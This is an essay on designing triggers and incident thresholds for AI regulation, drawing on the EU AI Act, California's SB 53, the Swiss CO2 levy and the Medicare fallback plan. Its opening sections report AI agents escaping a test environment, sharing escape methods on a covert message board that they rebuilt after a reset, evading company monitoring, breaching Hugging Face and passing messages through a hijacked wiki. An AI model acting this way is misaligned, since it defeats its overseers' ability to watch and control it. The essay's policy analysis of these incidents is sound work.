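In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarises what OpenAI staff told a security conference in August. Separate copies of the model had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared ways of escaping the test environment. OpenAI reset the board and closed the gaps that had allowed it, but a copy that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring did not catch the scheme, and staff learned of it about two months later through an outage caused by unusual traffic.

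A government worried about losing control of AI could hardly get a clearer warning than this incident, but it may or may not qualify as a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, and leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. The table compares these four harms with what Hugging Face disclosed.

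| Harm in the definition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None reported |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Possible if the attacker saw personal data; Hugging Face was still checking for effects on customer data |
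| Serious harm to property or the environment | Access to some internal datasets; no sign of tampering with public models |

The breach may therefore not qualify on a strict reading, but it does on a looser one. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, classes it as direct harm to property. The monitor does not represent the OECD's official view, but this classification shows that the same facts can fall on either side of a threshold as vague as "serious harm".

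Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty for a different reason. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. The most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities happen before release, so an exemption for testing could exclude many of the most informative incidents. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

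Other lawyers disagree. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the breach, although future incidents may escape the duty. They note that OpenAI told the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, about it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) says it is unclear what happens when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems.

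### When nothing measurable has gone wrong

In another OpenAI case, the company's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that they stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended AI behavior that causes no measurable damage.

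OpenAI filed a report anyway, though the European Commission would not say when. It did not report a security incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the AI Office knew about that incident and was in touch with the company, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A vague threshold leaves much of the decision about whether the trigger has activated to the company that would have to respond.

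The Commission has tried to make reporting less threatening. Its November 2025 template for providers of the most powerful models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Earlier draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covered only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models.

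Officials can act even when a definition is vague. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had been involved in a similar incident, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies by October. But lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the definition had clearly covered escapes, the AI Office could have started by examining the incident instead of first establishing its own powers.

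### Designing a better incident threshold

Even before the breach, researchers had found that incident rules were likely to miss important events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. Five cases led to a full response and two to an alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

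Gomez and colleagues then compared existing laws with the same cases. Under both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a company mostly has to report an incident only if it has caused harm. SB 53, for instance, covers the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know that someone stole the weights but have no way to see what the thief does with them. SB 53 requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

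Gomez and colleagues instead propose a short list of events that activate the response at once: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The World Health Organization uses the same method for diseases, requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this treatment for events that leave little time to intervene, are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm if nobody does, and follow a path that no single organisation can see as a whole. The Hugging Face breach would probably be on the list as a loss of control, so nobody would need to decide how badly the victim was harmed.

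Suppose one escape in 20 does serious harm. A rule triggered by the first escape, rather than by the first serious harm, would take effect before any serious harm 95% of the time. The disadvantage is that in all of those cases the rule would be responding to an escape that did no serious harm. That hardly matters if the response is a report and an investigation, but it matters a great deal if the response is a ban. A sensible law could therefore set a low threshold for reports and a higher one for restrictions.

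The size of the threshold also needs care. California's SB 53 counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms use several measures, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. California's financial threshold is about 10,000 times the EU's. A breach that seriously distressed 10,000 people would fall far below California's threshold.

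Some harms never reach a threshold because the law treats each event separately. At the peak of one case in the study, users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, but together they were a severe one. The financial rules avoid this problem by adding up incidents with the same cause. Tech Policy Press similarly criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. That assumption is too simple for cases like the one at OpenAI, where the copies shared a message board.

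Other harms are ongoing. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Since the number is never zero, a trigger that responds to any such harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance and responding to abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. If the share rose to 0.1% with the same number of users, about 200,000 more people would be affected. But companies define these problems differently and publish figures only occasionally, so regulators would first have to agree on what to count.

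Ten cases are too few to show how often the proposed criteria would work, and another team might have classified some of them differently. The ricin case also shows that a trigger requiring proof of AI's involvement can fail to activate when it should. Other industries have more experience with incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine of them and considers how mandatory thresholds, voluntary reports and near-miss reports could each contribute.

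A trigger tied to an incident works only if someone notices the incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI incident, developers have nearly all the early information and the least reason to share it. They see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, but a company can't report what it has missed. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the German wiki where the agents had left about 18,000 posts.

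## Whether the response follows when the condition is met

A trigger is of little use if the government cancels the response once the condition is met. In the worked example, a cancelled response does as much damage as a missed alarm, so an otherwise perfect trigger beats the permanent rule only if the response follows more than 40% of the time. Companies that took the threat seriously will also have reacted to it already, and if the anticipation cost is 2, the response has to follow more than 60% of the time.

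### Why a government might back out

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. In one of their examples, a government that wants no houses on a flood plain should announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, the government will prefer to protect them. People who foresee this will build despite the announcement.

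Suppose a government announces that it will suspend a class of AI agents for a year if one of them causes a serious accident. The threat is meant to make companies careful, but an accident happens anyway. Suspending the agents now would cost 30 in lost output and prevent only 20 of further harm. Since it is too late to make companies more careful before the accident, the government does better by letting the agents run.

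Companies that expect the government to back down have less reason to be careful. In an earlier example, a company would spend 8 on safety work to halve a 20% chance of triggering a ban that would cost it 110. If the ban is certain to follow once triggered, the work saves the company 11 on average. If the company thinks the government is less than 73% likely to go through with the ban, the work is no longer worth its cost.

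A government might still carry out a threatened suspension to keep its other threats believable. It might also have a good reason to cancel, for instance if investigators find a cheap way to prevent further accidents. A trigger that nobody can cancel therefore gives up some option value. But allowing cancellation is difficult because companies lobbying against a response will always say that circumstances have changed, and sometimes they will be right.

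These companies have a strong reason to lobby, because the response would cost each of them a lot and they can see an indicator approaching its threshold. Gould and Van Loo explain that Congress rarely legislates against future risks because the few firms that would bear the costs resist, and such firms would also have reason to push for repeal. But repealing a trigger requires Congress to pass a law, and *Radical Optionality* notes that only 27 bills became law in 2023. The gridlock that makes waiting without a trigger unreliable also protects a trigger once Congress has adopted it. Companies may not need repeal, though, if they can persuade an agency to delay the response or interpret the condition narrowly.

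Unconditional rules have the same weakness, as the EU showed when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems five weeks before they were due to apply. But this weakness affects them mainly before they take effect, whereas a trigger may have to stay in place for decades without visibly benefiting anyone.

### Popular payments and unpopular restrictions

Ayres, Edlin and Shiller recognise that later governments could change the terms of inequality insurance, but argue in the Gulf Times that cutting benefits many people receive would be politically difficult. This is plausible once payments have begun. Before then, repeal takes away only a promise, while high earners can already see the tax coming. The insurance is therefore easiest to cancel just before it first pays out. A small payment from the start, like the one in Marinescu's plan, would give the public something to defend. Some benefits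 can still end after payments begin, as emergency unemployment benefits did when Congress repeatedly let them lapse.

The argument is much weaker for restrictions on companies. People who avoid a cyberattack because a government restricted a model will never know that they benefited, but the model's users will notice that they have lost it. Popular benefits are hard to withdraw, and this can work against restricting an AI tool that millions of people use every day. Companies face similar pressure over their own promises, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because competitors might not stop.

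Support for a restriction also depends on when it activates. After a serious accident, the public may demand more than the trigger provides. A capability trigger activates before anyone has been hurt, when a company can say that its product has done no harm. A government will therefore find it hardest to act on the triggers best suited to catastrophic risks.

### Making each step small

Carbon taxes offer a partial solution. Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams (2017), in *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax Through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism*, consider how Congress could write a tax that rises whenever emissions exceed a target. If Congress writes the increases into the law, companies and voters can be more confident that later legislators will not retreat. If Congress votes on each increase, it can use new information, but the targets become little more than a guide. Hafstead and colleagues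 also point out that Congress can always relax a limit whose cost becomes unacceptable.

Since a very large increase makes Congress more likely to intervene, they generally prefer small, frequent changes. One of their formulas sets the percentage change in the tax at

α × (E − T)/T, up to a maximum of 100%

where E is actual emissions, T is the target and α determines how strongly the tax responds. If α is 10 and emissions are 3% above the target, the tax rises by 30%. In an earlier design by Metcalf, the tax grows 4% a year faster than inflation, and 10% faster while emissions are too high. After five years, a tax that began at 100 would be about 122 in real terms on the normal path and 161 on the faster one.

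A levy on AI use could rise a little each year that employment stayed below a threshold. No single increase would be worth an expensive fight, although an industry could still campaign against the whole schedule. Gradual steps would not work for a model that can assist with biological weapons, because strong enough restrictions would come too late.

### The Swiss carbon levy

Switzerland has tested a trigger of this kind. A 1999 law provided for a levy on carbon dioxide from thermal fuels, such as heating oil and gas. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Imposition of the CO2 levy on thermal fuels*, the levy took effect in 2008 because emissions from these fuels had not fallen enough. The levy began at 12 francs per tonne and reached 36 francs by 2012.

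Further increases depended on emissions in particular years. The table lists the steps in Article 94 of the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012), as published by droit-bilingue.ch.

| Year of emissions | Threshold (share of 1990 emissions) | New levy per tonne | Start of new levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Above 79% | 60 francs | January 2014 |
| 2014 | Above 76% | 72 francs | January 2016 |
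| 2014 | Above 78% | 84 francs | January 2016 |
| 2016 | Above 73% | 96 francs | January 2018 |
| 2016 | Above 76% | 120 francs | January 2018 |
| 2020 | Above 67% | 120 francs | January 2022 |

Emissions were too high in all four years, and the levy rose each time. For example, Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets* reports that emissions in 2020 were 31% below their 1990 level instead of the required 33%. The levy therefore rose from 96 to 120 francs, even though the miss was narrow and voters had rejected a higher levy only months earlier.

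In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised the maximum levy to 210 francs and added a surcharge on plane tickets, according to BNN Bloomberg. The count was 1,671,210 votes against and 1,568,032 in favor (Swiss Federal Council, 2021). The increase that followed in January 2022 was already in law, so it needed no new vote. This suggests that a trigger can deliver a response that might not win a majority when the condition is met, although the voters were judging a larger package.

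Several features made the increases easier to carry out. The last increase added only about 6 centimes to a litre of heating oil, and firms could avoid the levy by joining the Swiss emissions trading system. Officials also adjust emissions for the weather before comparing them with the thresholds, as the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics* explains. A cold or mild winter therefore does not by itself determine whether the levy rises. No similarly simple correction would remove the effect of a recession from an AI unemployment trigger.

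The levy was less automatic in law than in practice. Under the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011), also on droit-bilingue.ch, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, "may" raise the levy to at most 120 francs if the country misses its interim targets. The government committed itself to exact steps in an ordinance, but it could have amended that ordinance. It added the step for 2020 only in November of that year, which left almost no time to reduce that year's emissions in response.

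The record shows that a government can keep this kind of promise, but not that the thresholds were well designed. Because Switzerland missed every target, a levy that rose on fixed dates would have had much the same effect. The condition made a clear difference in 2018, when emissions had fallen enough for the levy to rise to 96 francs instead of 120. Emissions fell over the whole period, but the levy was one of several possible causes.

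A later revision of the law kept the levy at 120 francs, according to The Swiss Times' *Councils revise the CO2 Act for the coming years*, so higher emissions will no longer raise it. The government wants to use a new emissions trading system to meet its later targets, Swissinfo reports. An AI trigger could reach a similar limit if legislators set a maximum response that turns out to be too weak.

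### The Medicare fallback

The United States has a trigger that has never activated. In 2003, Congress added drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and relied on private companies to sell it. Some legislators worried that companies would avoid certain areas, so the law, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Access to a Choice of Qualified Prescription Drug Coverage*, guarantees everyone a choice of at least two plans from different companies. At least one must be a stand-alone drug plan, the kind that people in traditional Medicare need. If an area has too few plans, the health secretary can approve ones that leave the insurer with less risk. If that fails, the secretary "shall" provide a fallback plan.

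The programme never came close to meeting the condition in its early years. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in *Fallback Plan Contracting*, a page last updated in December 2005, that it was not seeking fallback contractors because so many private plans were taking part. In 2026, Hawaii still had eight stand-alone plans and California had 12, according to KFF's *Number of Medicare Stand-alone Prescription Drug Plans (PDPs)*.

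The policy succeeded if its aim was to make drug coverage available everywhere, but the threat of a fallback probably contributed little. KFF Health News' *Obama’s Speech Leaves Room For Snowe’s Compromise To Put Off Public Option* attributes the result to payments high enough to attract insurers throughout the country. A trigger may stay inactive because the threat worked, because the harm was unlikely anyway, or because another policy prevented it.

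The threshold looks worse if the aim was affordable coverage, because it counts plans, not their prices. An area could have one very expensive stand-alone plan and still meet the requirement if another company sold a suitable plan through Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. According to KFF's *The Uncertain Future of Medicare’s Stand-Alone Prescription Drug Plan Market* (2025), the average person could choose from 30 stand-alone plans in 2021 but only 14 in 2025. The number that people on low incomes could join without paying a premium fell from eight to two.

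Officials responded to rising premiums at their own discretion instead of using the trigger. In 2024, they set up temporary subsidies for stand-alone plans. According to KFF's *CMS's Decision to End Temporary Subsidies to Medicare's Stand-Alone Drug Plans* (2026), the subsidies cost $9.8 billion over the next two years and will end after 2026. They lowered the average monthly premium by $26 in 2025 and $16 in 2026. KFF's *The Average Monthly Premium for Medicare Part D Stand-Alone Plans* (2026) projects that without them, the average will rise from $34 to $51 in 2027 unless people switch plans.

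It is also unclear how quickly a fallback plan could have started. The Medicare agency planned to publish more about contracting only when a region approached the two-plan threshold. According to Pink Sheet's *Medicare Rx “Fallback” Plans Ensured Small Role Under CMS Rule*, a proposed rule would have barred a company that ran a fallback plan in one region from bidding as an ordinary stand-alone plan anywhere in the country for three years. Few large insurers would have wanted to run a fallback plan under that rule.

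### A trigger that neither side trusted

The Medicare fallback became a precedent in the 2009 debate over President Obama's health reforms. Senator Olympia Snowe proposed creating a public insurance plan in any state where private insurers failed to offer affordable coverage to 95% of residents. She intended it as a compromise between people who wanted a public plan immediately and people who wanted none.

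The political scientist Jacob Hacker, in *Trigger Unhappy*, argued that a workable trigger needs a measurable standard, timely data and a response that quickly fixes the problem. He thought the proposed triggers for a public health insurance plan failed on all three. They measured premiums after government subsidies, for example, so larger subsidies would have made a public plan less likely. A state's average premium could also look acceptable while people in one part of the state paid far more. Hacker, who supported a public plan, concluded that triggers mainly give politicians political cover.

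Opponents of a public plan disliked the trigger too. Stuart Butler (2009), in *The Legislative Trigger and the Public Health Care Option*, warned that governors could manipulate the coverage figures in either direction and that nobody had settled who would judge the result. He also thought the response would be out of date by the time it activated. If Congress had passed President Clinton's health plan with a trigger, he argued, it would have forced states to adopt a rigid form of managed care just as everyone else was abandoning it. He rejected the Medicare precedent because the 2003 law did not allow a government body to run the fallback plan.

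Supporters expected the trigger for a public plan never to activate, while opponents feared that a later Congress would make it activate too easily. Dean Rosen, a former Republican health adviser, told KFF Health News that Congress might lower the criteria once the mechanism existed. The 2010 law contained neither a public plan nor a trigger for one. A trigger can help people with different forecasts agree, as Karnofsky hopes, but they must also trust future legislators not to change it.

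The Swiss levy does fairly well on Hacker's three tests. Its standard was measurable, and each increase began a year after the measured year ended. An AI trigger tied to "meaningful" job displacement would fail the first test, and one that relied on tax data by income group would fail the second. Whether an AI trigger passed the third would depend largely on what the government had built beforehand.

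### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to start preparing now. In *Radical Optionality*, they assume that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what form the change will take, and that a technology this important militarily will need some government oversight. They point out that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

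In the worked example, if each of the two periods lasts two years, a perfect trigger activates two years after the system's release and has an expected cost of 14. Each year of delay in the response adds 5, so with a delay of about 14 months the trigger is no better than the permanent rule.

Their main proposals, and the costs they concede, are as follows.

| Measure | What the government gains | Cost that Winter and Bullock concede |
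|---|---|---|
| Published safety information | Outside experts can examine companies' plans | Publication may expose trade secrets |
| Confidential reports to an agency | Details about tests and security | Reports could become onerous |
| Independent audits | A check on whether companies follow adequate plans | A heavier burden than reporting |
| Whistleblower protection | Early warnings from employees | Frivolous lawsuits and leaked secrets |
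| Government testing | Its own evidence about models | Mainly public money |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Rules that still cover the most capable models | Less democratic control |

Winter and Bullock think existing whistleblower law leaves gaps. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees, such as those responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. In the EU, protection generally covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan US bill that would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security.

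Under one proposal, Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. The center's British counterpart has about ten times as much funding. The proposal also includes a reserve corps of industry experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Definitions need to be flexible because technology can make a fixed one obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature could amend the law.

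Some of their measures keep later responses possible. A trigger that delays a model's release achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the model's weights. They therefore recommend detailed security standards that companies would have to meet to win government contracts. They also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a bill by 99 votes to 1. Because Congress passes few laws, the ban might have left the country with neither state nor federal AI rules.

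### Is the burden negligible?

Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would barely affect innovation. They say a proposed federal reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. That description understates the work behind each email, but the companies already ran many of the tests they would have reported. None of them objected to the basic idea during the consultation, although some asked for changes to what they would report and how often. Winter and Bullock's claim is probably close to the truth for reporting duties.

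The option-value argument is less convincing for flexible definitions. Legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to SB 1047 to reassure small companies that the bill would not apply to them. If an agency can change the definition, a start-up can't be sure that it will remain exempt. Evidence on trade policy suggests that such uncertainty can discourage investment even if the agency never uses its power.

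A more capable government may also be more likely to regulate. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that an unprepared government will ban its product, which would cost the company 110. Its expected cost is 11. If preparation replaces that risk with a 25% chance of a well-designed rule costing 30, the expected cost falls to 7.5. But if preparation only raises the chance of the same ban to 15%, the expected cost rises to 16.5. Winter and Bullock expect better information to make governments less heavy-handed, and they rely on elected politicians to restrain officials who go too far. Nobody has measured whether preparation would do more to make regulation less heavy-handed or to make it more likely.

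The proposal also leaves open who decides when to act. Bullock (2026) admits that people may disagree about when regulating advanced AI has become a matter of national security. One reader commented that this decision is harder than building the capacity. The essay does not propose wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. That caution is reasonable, but it means a government might know a model is dangerous and still have to wait for a new law before restricting it.

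A trigger would settle in advance part of the decision whether to respond, and government capacity would make the trigger more reliable. A government with its own testers does not have to take a company's word that a model is below the threshold. Congress also has an easy excuse to postpone a response if it expects the agency to lack the staff to carry it out.

### Reviewing rules on a schedule

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener favours another way of keeping policy flexible, called planned adaptation. When a government adopts a rule under this approach, it also commits to collecting evidence and reviewing the rule later, usually at regular intervals. US law, for instance, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years.

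*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which draws on Wiener's work, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because governments know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. For extreme risks, it also recommends scenario planning, so that officials can imagine a disaster before it happens. It advises governments to prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it, because people can be expected to evade regulation or react against it.

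A scheduled review commits the government to reconsidering the rule, while a trigger commits it to a particular response. Reviewers can consider harms that nobody foresaw and replace an indicator that has stopped working. A review of the Medicare fallback could have added a price condition, for example, and a review of the Swiss levy could have added further steps. But reviewers can also choose to change nothing, so companies can lobby them at each review.

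Reviews can also be slow. If reviews are five years apart and a danger appears at a random time between them, the next review begins two and a half years later on average. An AI law could require a review every year or two and an extra one as soon as a serious incident occurs. It could also let the response take effect while the review is under way.

### Who should activate the response

Somebody or something has to determine that the condition has been met and start the response. With automatic activation, the law changes once an official figure passes the threshold. With delegated activation, an agency or minister decides. With legislative activation, the legislature has to vote again.

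Automatic activation is the fastest option if the figures arrive promptly. The legislators who adopted the trigger are accountable for it, though they may have left office by the time it activates. The main weakness of automatic activation is that nobody checks whether the figure still indicates what the legislators thought it would. Automatic activation is easiest to justify for payments, because an unnecessary payment does less damage than an unnecessary ban.

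An agency can recognise a faulty figure or a danger that the law describes badly, but it can also hesitate to act. US law requires the health secretary to provide a fallback plan ("shall"), while Swiss law only permits the government to raise the levy ("may"). Voters can hold an agency to account only indirectly, and some powers are hard to delegate to one. Hafstead and colleagues think that letting a US agency set tax rates might be unconstitutional and that Congress would be unwilling to do it anyway.

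A new vote gives the response the clearest democratic support and lets legislators use everything they have learned. It is also the slowest method and the easiest for lobbyists to block, although Congress has acted fairly reliably on unemployment benefits in recessions. Under a compromise that Hafstead and colleagues attribute to the economist Joseph Aldy, the president would recommend a change in the carbon tax, and Congress would have to vote for or against it.

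The best method depends on the costs of missed harm and false alarms. Suppose automatic activation catches 90% of real harm with a 30% false-alarm rate, an agency catches 70% with a 10% rate, and a legislature catches 40% with a 2% rate. These figures are invented, but they reflect the differences described above. The table gives the expected costs in the worked example, then with a more expensive response, and finally with more severe harm. The last row adds a quick review to automatic activation, assuming the review ends every false alarm after a quarter of the period and never cancels a justified response.

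| Activation | Worked example | Response costs 30 instead of 10 | Harm is 600 instead of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 17.4 | 25.8 | 136.2 |
| Delegated | 17.8 | 22.2 | 158.2 |
| Legislative | 20.2 | 22.1 | 193.0 |
| Automatic, then a quick review | 15.6 | 20.4 | 134.4 |

Without a review, automatic activation is best when the response is cheap or the harm is severe. When the response is expensive and the harm is moderate, automatic activation is worse than having no policy, which would cost 24. Adding a quick review gives the lowest cost in every column.

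But a review also gives companies a chance to get a justified response cancelled. If the harm is 600, the review lowers the expected cost by only 1.8, and wrongly cancelling more than about 2% of justified responses would outweigh that benefit. For dangers of that size, the law could keep the restriction in force unless the legislature votes to lift it. Companies would then have to win a vote to end the restriction, rather than just prevent one.
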